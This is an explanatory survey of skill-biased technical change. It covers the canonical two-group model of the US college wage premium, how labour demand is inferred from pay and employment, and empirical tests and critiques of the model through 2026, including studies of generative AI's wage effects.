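# Skill-biased technical change, automation and the demand for new occupations

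## Occupations, skills and tasks, and how demand for them is measured

Skill-biased technical change is technical change that raises the demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. It became the standard explanation for why university graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' pay in the United States in the 1980s, even though there were more graduates than before. Dividing workers into more and less educated groups proved too coarse to describe what computers did in offices and factories. Economists then turned to automation, the transfer to machines or software of tasks that people did before, and to the new occupations that grow while old ones shrink. Generative AI has revived interest in the subject because it can do parts of graduates' jobs. Researchers cannot observe the demand for a kind of work directly, so they have to define the work and then infer the demand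 from pay and employment.

### A bookkeeper's job

In official classifications, an occupation is a category of jobs with similar duties. One such category in the United States is bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, who numbered 1,613,400 in 2024 and had median pay of $50,670 a year in 2025. These figures come from the entry *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The entry also lists 28 tasks, including matching order forms with invoices, reconciling bank records, preparing the payroll, issuing bills, completing tax forms and answering the telephone. It separately lists the skills the work requires, such as mathematics, reading comprehension and active listening.

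In a survey of the field, *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A clerk's arithmetic, for example, produces output only when the clerk uses it for a task such as reconciling an account. If workers with a given skill always did the same tasks, the distinction would make no practical difference, and older studies could safely measure skill by schooling alone. The distinction matters when tasks are reassigned. Software that matches invoices to orders does not make the clerk less numerate, but it reduces the employer's need for that ability. The same software may also help the clerk with another part of the job. Autor gives the example of airline gate agents. Machines took over printing boarding passes, while computers helped agents find stranded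 passengers another flight more quickly.

### Why employment figures are not enough

A firm hires a bookkeeper because it needs its accounts kept. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that demand for the worker depends on demand for what the worker produces and on how much of the worker's time each unit of output takes. If software halves the hours that a set of accounts requires and the number of accounts stays the same, demand for bookkeepers' hours also halves. But bookkeeping has also become cheaper, and if small businesses respond by buying more than twice as much, demand for hours rises. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, sorted demand shifts along similar lines into those within industries, as when a bank changes its methods and needs a different mix of staff, and those between industries, as when customers buy fewer manufactured goods and more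 medical care while each industry keeps hiring the same mix.

The number of people in an occupation reflects supply as well as demand. If the number of bookkeepers rises by ten per cent, businesses may want more bookkeeping, or colleges may have trained more people who then accept lower pay to get work. Pay helps to distinguish these cases, since it tends to rise in the first and fall in the second. Demand can also fall while employment stays steady, because workers with few alternatives may stay where they are and earn less. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, report a pattern of this kind. They found a 4.9 per cent decline in wages between occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure to generative AI, but no statistically detectable change in employment.

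### Inferring a shift in demand

Consider a town with 1,000 workers, some of them graduates, in two different years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 200 | 250 |
| Other workers | 800 | 750 |
| Graduates per other worker | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Graduates' hourly pay | $30 | $32 |
| Other workers' hourly pay | $20 | $20 |
| Graduates' pay relative to others' | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The number of graduates relative to other workers has risen by a third, and their relative pay has also risen. If relative demand, the ratio of graduates to other workers that employers want at any given pay ratio, had not changed, employers would have hired the extra graduates only at a lower relative wage. Relative demand must therefore have risen by more than relative supply.

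How much relative demand rose depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes. An elasticity of 2 means, roughly, that a 1 per cent rise in one group's relative pay leads employers to cut its relative numbers by 2 per cent. With that elasticity and unchanged demand, the extra graduates in the example would have pushed the pay ratio down from 1.5 to about 1.3. Since the ratio actually rose to 1.6, relative demand must have grown by about 52 per cent. The estimate is 42 per cent with an elasticity of 1 and 73 per cent with an elasticity of 4. In this example, relative demand rose whatever the elasticity.

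It is harder to tell whether demand has risen or fallen when pay and the number of workers move in opposite directions. If the supply of graduates grows and their pay falls relative to that of other workers, demand for graduates may have stayed the same, risen a little or fallen. Only an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two groups can separate these cases, and that elasticity may change over time. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao concluded that American employers found it easier to substitute between college-educated and high-school-educated workers after about 2000 than in the 1970s and 1980s.

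Katz and Murphy applied the reasoning in the example to 64 groups of American workers, defined by sex, schooling and experience. For each pair of periods, they multiplied each group's change in relative pay by its change in relative numbers and added up the products. If demand is stable, the sum cannot be positive, because relative pay should on the whole fall for groups whose relative numbers grow. Among the periods centred on 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980, five of the six comparisons gave a negative sum and the sixth a very small positive one. Comparing each of these periods with the one centred on 1985 gave a positive sum in all four cases. Changes in supply alone could therefore explain most of the earlier changes in relative pay, but not those of the 1980s. From 1963 to 1987, graduates' share of hours worked rose from 13.0 to 26.3 per cent and their relative pay also rose, as in the imaginary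 town.

This reasoning assumes that employers choose how many people to hire at the going wage, so it is weaker where a union bargains over jobs as well as pay. Katz and Autor, in *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality*, therefore treat institutions such as unions and minimum wages as a third influence on pay, alongside supply and demand. Establishing that demand has shifted also does not establish the cause, which could be technology, imports or a change in what consumers buy.

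### The college wage premium and the labour share

The pay ratio in the example corresponds to the college wage premium, the most closely watched number in this literature. The premium is the percentage by which graduates' pay exceeds that of workers with only a high-school education. In the third quarter of 2026, full-time workers with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of $1,752 a week, against $993 for high-school graduates, a premium of 76 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). McKay (2025) reports in *What happened to the college wage premium?* that the gap in average wages rose from about 39 per cent in 1980 to 79 per cent in 2000 and has hardly moved over the two decades since.

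Such figures are not always comparable. The Bureau counts people with medical and law degrees as graduates, and it does not adjust its medians for a workforce that grows older or more female. Katz and Murphy avoided part of this problem by computing pay for 320 narrow groups and averaging them with fixed weights, so that changes in the mix of workers would not appear as changes in pay. Many papers also state the premium in log points, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two wages. A premium of 76 per cent is 0.57 on that scale.

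Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), estimate that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. Their supply-and-demand accounting implies that relative demand for graduates also fell, in the first sustained decline of a series that goes back to 1914. Inferring a fall in demand from the falling premium requires an assumption about the elasticity, which measures how easily graduates and other workers replace each other.

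The labour share of income is the share of the value of output that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. It equals the average wage times the number of workers, divided by the value of output. If a firm pays 60 per cent of its output in wages, and output per worker then rises by 10 per cent but pay by only 5, the share falls to about 57 per cent even though every worker is paid more. Autor's lecture slides *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)* (2026) reproduce estimates in which the share has declined since 1975 in the United States, Japan, China and Germany. The measure matters for automation because when a machine takes over a task, the income from that task moves to the machine's owner.

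### Where the numbers come from

Long histories of pay and occupation rely on the census, held every ten years, and on household surveys. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025), for example, measures the college premium from the US census and the American Community Survey. The monthly Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households and is more timely, but interviewers ask only a quarter of the sample about earnings, and the earnings figures exclude the self-employed. A government shutdown also stopped collection in October 2025, leaving no reliable earnings estimate for that quarter.

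None of these surveys records what people do all day, so American researchers attach O*NET's task descriptions to the surveys' occupation codes. The same descriptions underlie most scores of AI exposure, which rate how far AI could do an occupation's tasks. Autor was "at best only moderately comfortable" with attaching O*NET descriptions to survey data. The practice treats all bookkeepers as doing identical work, and it misses changes in the work until someone updates the entry. O*NET also offered some 400 rating scales in 2009, so researchers could easily pick the ones that suited them. Missing changes within occupations looks like a serious problem, because German surveys that asked workers directly about their activities showed that most of the change in the tasks Germans did between 1979 and 1999 took place inside detailed occupations. A smaller part came from people moving between occupations.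 Asking workers can also mislead. When Autor and a colleague asked Americans how much of their day went on short, repetitive tasks, cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks did, even though a repetitive task like mopping floors was very hard to automate when Autor was writing.

Job advertisements show what employers are looking for. McKay describes a count of online postings in which the ratio of advertisements that required a degree to those that did not fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. Vacancies are an imperfect guide to job growth, because employers also advertise to replace people who leave. For example, O*NET OnLine lists 170,000 projected openings for bookkeeping clerks, even though their number is projected to fall.

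Researchers can use online career profiles and résumés to follow individuals from firm to firm. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. But people write these documents themselves, and not everyone has one. Payroll processors have records of actual monthly pay for millions of employees, but only at their client firms. Government records of unemployment-insurance claims cover whole states but miss anyone who does not claim, including most people looking for a first job.

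### Comparing changes between groups

Suppose employment in the occupations a new technology affects grows by 4 per cent in the three years after it arrives. That growth alone doesn't show the technology's effect, since the whole economy may have been expanding. Researchers usually subtract the growth of occupations the technology hardly touches. If those grew by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is 4 − 10 = −6 percentage points. This method is called difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design for estimating effects without an experiment.

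The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the technology, a condition known as parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out this condition and two others that are easy to overlook. The first is that people must not have reacted before the starting date, which employers may well do if they stop hiring because they expect a technology to arrive. The second is that the effect must not spill over to the comparison group. It often will in a labour market, because workers such as bookkeepers who lose their jobs apply for other office work, and pay and employment change there too.

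Researchers cannot observe how the affected occupations would have fared without the technology, so they look at the years before it came. If the affected occupations were already growing 4 points more slowly than the rest, most of the 6-point gap in the example is not due to the new technology. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment-insurance claims to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to climb in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. When they compared outcomes before and after the release, they found a large apparent effect of exposure. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, which had started rising eight months before the release.

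Finding no difference in trends before the starting date would be reassuring but not conclusive. Roth and colleagues note that tests for earlier differences often lack the statistical power to detect them, and that groups with similar past trends can still diverge for an unrelated reason just as the technology arrives. They describe a more cautious procedure, in which the researcher assumes that the trends may diverge after the starting date by as much as they ever did before it, and reports the full range of effects consistent with that assumption.

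## The model of technology that favours educated workers, 1969–1992

Between 1979 and 1987, the pay gap between American college graduates and workers with only a high-school education widened, even though the number of graduates in the workforce kept growing. In the 1970s, the gap had narrowed as the supply of graduates grew. Katz and Murphy calculated the changes below from the March rounds of the Current Population Survey. They are in log points (hundredths of a log unit), so one point is about 1 per cent when changes are small.

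| Change in log points | 1963–71 | 1971–79 | 1979–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates' real weekly pay | +25.5 | −10.1 | +7.7 |
| High-school graduates' real weekly pay | +16.7 | +1.4 | −4.0 |
| Gap between them | +8.8 | −11.5 | +11.7 |
| Graduates' share of all labour supplied | +17.8 | +24.1 | +15.6 |

The college wage premium swung most among young workers. College graduates with up to five years' experience earned 1.61 times as much as similar high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. Since changes in supply alone could not explain the rise in the 1980s, economists looked for causes of higher demand for college graduates, and technology was the leading candidate.

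Technology has not always favoured educated workers. Goldin and Katz (1996) point out in *Technology, Skill, and the Wage Structure* that the move from the artisan's shop to the factory reduced the demand for skilled workers. Katz and Margo later found that the more capital-intensive American factories of 1880 employed a larger share of low-skilled workers. A theory of the 1980s therefore had to explain why newer equipment should favour the educated.

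### Griliches and Tinbergen

In 1969, Zvi Griliches proposed that machinery replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, a hypothesis called capital-skill complementarity. He drew on differences in the mix of skills between American regions. A factory that installs an automatic loom, for example, needs fewer people to tend looms but still needs a mechanic and a production planner, and perhaps more of their time. If the hypothesis is right, ordinary investment in machinery raises the relative demand for skilled workers even without new inventions.

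The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen added the supply of education to the analysis. His *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour* (Tinbergen, 1974) is the usual reference for the idea of a race between education and technology, and Heckman (2018), in *The Race between Demand and Supply*, credits him with introducing it. Technology raises the demand for educated workers, and schools and universities raise the supply. The pay gap widens when demand grows faster than supply and narrows when supply grows faster.

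Three years later, in *Income Distribution*, Tinbergen (1977) described a test on Mexican data from 1960. Tinbergen divided workers into five levels of schooling and estimated how many workers at each level employers would want if Mexico had Japan's mix of industries. Pay was about 1.1 per cent higher where this estimate of demand was 1 per cent higher, and about 1.6 per cent lower where actual supply was 1 per cent higher. With only five observations the exact numbers mean little, but the direction of both results was consistent with the theory.

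Tinbergen also wanted data on what jobs required as well as on what workers could do, and complained that American surveys recorded almost nothing about the jobs. The personnel department of AKZO, a Dutch company, had data on both. The top of a worker's pay scale at AKZO rose strongly with the education the job required. After Tinbergen controlled for this requirement, the top of the scale was slightly lower for workers who had more education themselves. In the following years, economists adopted a model that left out job requirements and classified workers by schooling alone.

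### Two kinds of labour

The model imagines an economy that makes a single product with two kinds of labour. H is the amount of work that graduates supply and L is the amount that everyone else supplies. In the notation of Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, total output Y is

Y = [(AL × L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AH × H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

AH and AL measure how productive graduates and other workers are, respectively. If AH doubles, each graduate does the work of two, so economists call this kind of technology factor-augmenting. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is σ (sigma). The formula is a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however many graduates there are.

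In a competitive labour market, employers hire each kind of worker until the last hour is worth exactly what it costs. The wage then equals the extra output from one more unit of that labour. Differentiating the production function gives both wages:

wH = AH^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/H)^(1/σ)

wL = AL^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ)

Dividing the graduates' wage by the other wage removes Y. Taking logarithms then gives the equation at the centre of this literature:

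ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the college premium. On the right, the H/L term is the contribution of education, and the AH/AL term is the contribution of technology. The larger σ is, the less an increase in the supply of graduates depresses their pay. Acemoglu and Autor (2010) named this framework the canonical model in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*.

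In this equation, technology that makes graduates more productive raises their relative pay only if σ is greater than 1. Suppose that every house needs one set of drawings from an architect and one building crew, and that extra drawings cannot replace any of the crew's work, so σ is zero. If software doubles the number of drawings an architect can produce, builders need half as many architects per crew, and architects' relative pay falls. When σ is above 1, employers respond to cheaper graduate work by using much more of it in place of other work, and this outweighs the reduction in graduate hours needed for each task.

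If AH doubles while AL stays the same, the effect on graduates' relative pay depends on σ. Their relative pay halves when σ is 0.5, doesn't change when σ is 1, and rises by 22 per cent when σ is 1.41 and by 41 per cent when σ is 2. "Skill-biased" therefore describes a technology's effect on relative demand, which is not always the same as making skilled people more productive. When σ is below 1, an improvement in non-graduates' productivity raises the graduate premium.

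### Fitting the model to 25 years of pay

Katz and Murphy used annual figures for 1963 to 1987 from surveys of about 1.4 million workers. They first divided labour into two groups, counting people with twelve years of schooling as high-school labour and people with sixteen or more as college labour. They split the remaining workers between the two according to how closely their pay had moved with that of each group over the period. A worker with some college therefore counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate, and a high-school dropout as a little less than one high-school graduate.

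No survey measures AH/AL. Katz and Murphy assumed that technology pushed the premium up by the same amount every year, so that a straight line could stand in for it. Their estimate, with t for the year, was

ln(wH/wL) = constant + 0.033t − 0.709 ln(H/L)

The coefficient on supply is 1/σ, so σ is 1/0.709, or about 1.41. This is within the range of 1.0 to 2.0 that Freeman had found in earlier research in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*. With supply held constant, the trend would have raised the premium by 3.3 log points a year. In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) repeated the exercise for the same years and obtained an elasticity of about 1.6 and a trend of 2.7 log points a year.

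In this model, demand for graduates grew steadily throughout the period, while supply grew slowly in the 1960s, quickly in the 1970s as more people graduated from college, and slowly again in the 1980s. The premium therefore rose, fell and rose again. This explanation does not require a sudden change in technology around 1980. The equation accounts for about half of the variation in the premium and fits worst in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the premium stopped falling and began to rise.

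The standard error of the estimate puts the elasticity σ anywhere from about 1 to about 2.4, and the true uncertainty is greater because each year's figures closely resemble the previous year's. Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of the estimate, and they also inferred the path of demand from several assumed values of σ, as in the example of the town. Demand grew fairly steadily if σ is between 0.5 and 1, but if σ is moderate or high, demand growth slowed markedly in the 1970s and accelerated in the 1980s. So whether demand for graduates surged when office computers arrived depends on the value of σ, which the data don't determine precisely.

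The graduate pay premium could also have changed because graduates themselves had changed, rather than the demand for them. If colleges had begun admitting weaker students in the 1970s, graduates' average pay would have fallen for that reason alone. Katz and Murphy tested this by following groups of people who had entered the labour market at the same time and had already completed their education. The premium moved in much the same way within these groups, so they concluded that most of the change was in the price of graduates' skills.

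The 3.3 log points a year are the effect of technology on relative pay. The number of graduates that employers wanted at any given pay ratio, relative to other workers, grew faster, by about 4.5 per cent a year. The implied growth in AH/AL was faster still, at about 11 log points a year, because with σ at 1.41 only 29 per cent of a rise in relative productivity reaches relative pay. Over the 24 years, this would make graduates some fifteen times as productive, relative to other workers, as they had been in 1963. It is hard to believe that graduates' abilities changed that much, so AH/AL is better understood as a label for everything apart from supply that moved relative pay, including changes in what consumers bought and in the prices of machines.

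### A ten-year example

Suppose that the number of graduates relative to other workers rises by 30 log points, or about 35 per cent, in ten years. The increase in supply lowers the premium by about 21 log points (30 × 0.709), but the trend raises it by 33, so the premium rises by about 12 log points. If graduates earned 50 per cent more than high-school graduates at the start, they earn about 69 per cent more at the end.

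If relative supply grows by 60 log points instead, this lowers the premium by 43 log points. The trend still adds 33, so the premium falls by about 10 log points, from 50 per cent to roughly 36 per cent. The two forces balance when relative supply grows by about 47 log points a decade, so the ratio of graduates to other workers must rise by almost 60 per cent every ten years to keep the premium constant. Between 1963 and 1987, relative supply grew by an average of about 45 log points a decade, and the premium ended the period only moderately higher than it began.

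### Evidence from industries and machines

A straight-line trend in a regression is weak evidence about technology, because anything that grew steadily after 1963, such as the shift from manufacturing to services, would fit it equally well. Katz and Murphy tested that shift as an alternative explanation. If industries had not changed their methods, each should have employed proportionately fewer graduates as graduates became more expensive to hire, and the economy could have absorbed the extra graduates only through the growth of industries that used many of them. In fact, graduates' share of employment rose in almost every industry.

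To measure the size of the shift, they divided the economy into 150 cells, one for each of three broad occupational groups in 50 industries. They then calculated how much the demand for graduates would have grown if every cell had kept the same mix of workers while expanding or shrinking as it actually did. This accounted for about a third of the growth in demand. The other two-thirds took place within the cells, as businesses such as banks and steelworks did the same kind of work with more educated staff.

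Imports explained little of the shift in demand towards educated workers. Even on the assumption that imports displaced only production workers, trade between 1979 and 1985 raised the relative demand for male graduates by 1.5 per cent. It lowered the demand for women who had not finished high school, who were concentrated in clothing and textiles, by a substantial 4 per cent. The overall effect was still small compared with the growth in the supply of graduates.

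Berman, Bound and Griliches confirmed the pattern in 1994 with much narrower industries, dividing American manufacturing into 450. Most of the shift from production to non-production workers in the 1980s took place within these industries, and it was larger in those that invested more in computers and research. This correlation links the unexplained demand to technology, but both measures are imperfect. The share of non-production workers is a rough measure of skill because it includes filing clerks and sales staff. A shift within an industry is a rough measure of technological change because a firm that sends its assembly work abroad also ends up with a more educated staff at home without adopting new technology.

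Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, asked whether observable quantities could replace the unexplained trend. They returned to Griliches's hypothesis and put equipment into the production function as a separate input. In their model, employers can substitute equipment for unskilled labour more easily than for skilled labour. When equipment becomes cheaper, firms buy more of it, which raises the relative demand for skilled workers and their wage premium. Bowlus and colleagues note that this approach also gives skill-biased technical change a major role. The approach's advantage is that the growth of equipment, unlike AH/AL, can be checked against investment figures.

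### Goldin and Katz's longer history

*The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), also by Goldin and Katz, places machinery's shift from replacing artisans to complementing graduates early in the twentieth century, when factories adopted electric motors and continuous-process methods. In these methods, materials flow through the plant with little handling. Between 1909 and 1929, industries with more capital per worker and more purchased electricity paid their blue-collar workers substantially more. The 1940 figures, which include schooling, show that these industries also employed more educated blue-collar workers. The link between capital and skill was as strong in 1909–1919 as in recent decades.

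Yet inequality did not surge in those years. Goldin and Katz suggest that a growing supply of educated workers may have kept it from rising with the new technology. Secondary schooling spread rapidly across the United States between 1910 and 1940. By the late 1930s almost 68 per cent of Americans aged 14 to 17 were at school, while in Britain the figure was about 38 per cent at age 14 and only 4 per cent at 17. The explanation is an inference, since nobody can observe what American wages would have been without the new high schools.

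Goldin and Katz's later book, *The Race between Education and Technology*, applied the two-group model to the period from 1915 to 2005. They argued that technology favoured skill throughout, and that inequality rose after about 1980 because educational attainment had stopped growing fast enough to keep up. Acemoglu and Autor judged that the model explained the premium remarkably well over those nine decades, given that it used only one series for relative pay and one for relative supply. However, to explain the pay of high-school graduates relative to dropouts, Goldin and Katz had to let the elasticity of substitution change over time.

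### What two kinds of labour leave out

The equation does not distinguish between occupations. A bookkeeper and a care assistant who both left school at 18 count as the same input, L. If firms need fewer bookkeepers while families hire more care assistants, the demand for L may not change, and the shift between occupations would not appear in the model. Even a precise estimate of AH/AL would not help a school-leaver choose between the two jobs. The model's two average wages also cannot explain inequality among people with the same schooling and experience. Katz and Murphy found that this inequality had been growing since the early 1970s, including the years when the college premium was falling.

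The model also has difficulty explaining falling pay. In the formula for wL above, a rise in AH increases total output Y, and more output per non-graduate means a higher wage for non-graduates. Suppose that graduates receive 30 per cent of all pay and become 10 per cent more productive. With σ at 1.41, output rises by about 3 per cent, graduates' pay by 5 per cent and other workers' pay by 2 per cent, so the gap widens even though both groups earn more. A rise in AL also raises both groups' pay. Acemoglu and Autor observe that when a group's relative supply is not growing, technology can lower that group's real wage only by getting worse.

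Katz and Murphy's own figures did not fit the model well. From 1979 to 1987 the real pay of men with a high-school education and up to five years' experience fell by about 18 per cent. Their share of all labour supplied also fell by a third, which in the model should have raised their pay. Weaker unions and a declining real minimum wage may account for part of the fall in pay, but the model's record after 1987 raised further doubts. The two-group model also could not represent the possibility that machines were doing some of these men's work, because in it technology only makes workers more productive and never takes a task away from them. Economists later built the task models to allow for that.

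## Tests of the skill-bias model, 1992–2026

Katz and Murphy fitted their equation to data from 1963 to 1987, so data from later years can test it. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) put newer supply figures into the equation in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* and found that it tracked the college wage premium well until 1992. After that, it predicted a much larger premium than graduates received. Francis (2026) repeated the exercise in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology* and got the same result.

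The growth of supply explains the error. When Bowlus and colleagues re-estimated the equation on the original years, the trend added 2.7 log points a year to the premium, and each extra log point of relative supply subtracted 0.63. Relative supply grew by 4.4 per cent a year from 1963 to 1982, just enough to cancel the trend. Its growth then slowed to 1.9 per cent, which cancels only 1.2 log points, so the equation predicts that the premium will rise by about 1.5 log points a year for as long as supply grows at that rate. But the actual premium stopped rising in the early 2000s.

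Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, fitted a similar model to data from 1961 to 1996. By 2023 its prediction was about 25 log points too high. They put the actual premium that year at 71 per cent, which implies that the model predicted roughly 120 per cent.

### Re-estimating the equation on later years

When Bowlus and colleagues estimated the equation on data from 1988 to 2008 alone, they obtained an elasticity of substitution of −3.5. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, because it means that employers want relatively more graduates when graduates become relatively more expensive. The likely cause is that the sample starts after supply growth changed pace in the early 1980s. A regression needs years on both sides of that change to separate the effect of supply from the trend.

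Autor, Katz and Kearney corrected the equation by letting the trend slow after 1992. With this break, the data for 1963 to 2008 give an elasticity of 1.5, close to the original estimate, and the trend falls from 2.9 log points a year to 1.9. But this correction implies that technology favoured graduates less in the 1990s, while computers were spreading through offices. Autor, Katz and Kearney suggested that computers had affected routine and abstract work differently, a difference that a model with two kinds of labour cannot represent.

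### Computers, the minimum wage and pencils

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, took the timing of the rise in wage inequality as evidence against the technological explanation. Inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s and levelled off in the 1990s, although computers kept improving. The share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from 25 per cent in 1984 to 47 per cent in 1993, according to *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute working paper.

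The real minimum wage fitted the timing better. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its value by about a third. This helps explain why the lowest-paid workers fell behind, but it is less useful for explaining why graduates pulled away from workers in the middle, because few of those workers earned anywhere near the minimum.

Card and DiNardo also compared men's and women's pay. If technology had raised the reward for skill in general, women, who earned less than men, should have fallen further behind in the 1980s, but the gap narrowed. This argument depends on the assumption that lower pay reflects lower skill. Women's work experience was also changing, and perhaps discrimination against them was too. The rise in the graduate wage premium was also concentrated among younger workers, which is harder to reconcile with a technology that favours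 graduates of every age.

Krueger provided more direct evidence for the role of computers in 1993, reporting that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar workers who did not. DiNardo and Pischke, in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, applied the same method to three large German surveys. They found a similar premium for computers, but also large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and for sitting down at work. Since using a pencil is unlikely to raise a worker's pay, employers probably give desks and computers to people who would earn more anyway, for reasons the surveys do not record.

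The size of the American premium also suggests that it was not purely a return to computer skills. *Computers and the Wage Structure* notes that it equalled the return on about two years of schooling, far more training than most people need to use a computer. Research on the question largely stopped after the pencil study, until *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) returned to it with a later wave of the German data. The pencil study leaves open whether computers raised the demand for graduates as a group. If they did, competition among employers would also have raised the pay of graduates who never used a computer.

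### The supply of young graduates

Changes in supply may explain why the return to college rose more for younger men than for older men. Card and Lemieux (2000), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, found that the pay gap between American college and high-school graduates roughly doubled between 1975 and the mid-1990s among men aged 26 to 35. Among men aged 46 to 60, it was only slightly higher than in the 1960s and 1970s. The two-group model cannot produce this pattern because it treats graduates of all ages as perfect substitutes, so their premiums should rise and fall together.

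Card and Lemieux therefore assumed that employers can replace a younger graduate with an older one only imperfectly. In the notation used for the two-group model, the premium for age group j becomes

ln(wHj/wLj) = age constant + technology − (1/σE) ln(H/L) − (1/σA) [ln(Hj/Lj) − ln(H/L)]

Here σE is the elasticity of substitution between education groups, and σA is the elasticity between age groups with the same education. The expression in square brackets measures how plentiful graduates are in one age group compared with the whole workforce. Card and Lemieux estimated σA at about 5 and σE at 2 to 2.5. With σA at 5, the premium for the young rises by an extra 4 log points if graduates become 20 log points scarcer among the young than in the workforce as a whole.

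Young graduates did become scarcer in this sense. The share of American men with a degree roughly doubled in each age group between 1959 and 1975, but among those aged 26 to 30 it was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the mid-1970s. The growth of college education had stopped with people born around 1950. In Britain, this growth stopped and the premium for young graduates began to rise with people born about five years later. This match in timing is better evidence than a trend in a single country. However, in both countries the premium in 1980 was lower than supply and a steady trend can explain. In Canada, overall supply grew so steadily that Card and Lemieux could not separate its effect from the trend.

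### Allowing for changes in graduates' skills

People born in the 1950s went to college less often than those born just before them, so the graduates among them may have been more able on average. If so, part of their higher pay reflects more skill per hour of work, not a higher price for the same skill. Bowlus and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at older workers, assuming that people near the end of their careers no longer add to their skills. If the typical pay of a group of graduates in their fifties rises from one year to the next, the price of graduates' skill must have risen. Dividing the total pay of all graduates by this price gives the amount of skill they supply.

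On these measures, technology mattered much less. The premium rose by about 23 log points between 1980 and 2000, and Bowlus and colleagues attribute two-thirds of this to an improvement in graduates' skills relative to those of high-school graduates. Technology added about 20 log points, but growing supply took away 12. Their estimates of the elasticity also changed:

| Years and assumed path of technology | Elasticity, standard measures | Elasticity, corrected measures |
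|---|---|---|
| 1963–87, steady trend | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 1988–2008, steady trend | −3.5 | 3.8 |
| 1963–2008, steady trend | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 1963–2008, trend changes after 1992 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1963–2017, curved trend | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The wrong sign disappears, but the estimates still vary widely with the assumed path of technology. An earlier version of the work (Bowlus, Bozkurt and colleagues 2017, in *Wages and Employment*) reported that the corrected measures also removed the forecasting failure for the years up to 2008. When the team added data up to 2017, smooth trends fitted badly again. They then let technology's effect jump or change pace at each recession, or tied it to investment in computers and software. Both approaches give an elasticity of a little over 5 and show no slowdown in the 1990s.

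If the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points, the premium falls by 2 log points with an elasticity of 5, compared with 6 log points with an elasticity of 1.6, so expanding college education does less to reduce inequality at the higher elasticity. But the higher figure is imprecise. The standard error in the recession version is consistent with any elasticity from about 3 to nearly 30. The method also depends on older workers' skills keeping their value. If computers made some older graduates' knowledge obsolete, the resulting loss of pay would look like a fall in the price of skill, and the estimates would understate technology's role.

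### The charge of specification searching

Francis argues that when the model failed, economists kept adjusting it until it fitted. The main target is Goldin and Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology*. The book describes technology as favouring skill at much the same rate throughout the twentieth century. But in Francis's replication of its preferred equation, relative demand for graduates grows by 1.5 per cent a year until 1959, 4.4 per cent from then until 1992 and 3.0 per cent afterwards. Goldin and Katz also made a separate adjustment that lowers the premium in 1949, and justified it by citing stronger unions and the after-effects of wartime wage controls. They gave no comparable reason for the acceleration after 1959.

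In Francis's breakdown of this equation, the trend and its adjustments account for about 80 per cent of the variation in the premium and the supply of graduates for about 15 per cent. A close fit is weak evidence when researchers have chosen the breaks after seeing the data. Autor, Goldin and Katz extended the data to 2017 in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), and Francis added the years to 2023. The book's equation, estimated on data up to 2005, predicts a surge in the premium after 2005 that did not happen. Its predictions for 2006 to 2023 are far less accurate than the premium's average over those years, although that average is hard to beat when the premium hardly moves.

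Francis also questions whether the data show any effect of supply. Two series that drift over decades can appear related by chance, so statisticians check whether they return to a stable relationship after moving apart, a property called cointegration. Francis found no reliable sign of cointegration between 1963 and 2023. In year-to-year changes, a 1 per cent rise in relative supply went with a 0.05 per cent fall in the premium, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

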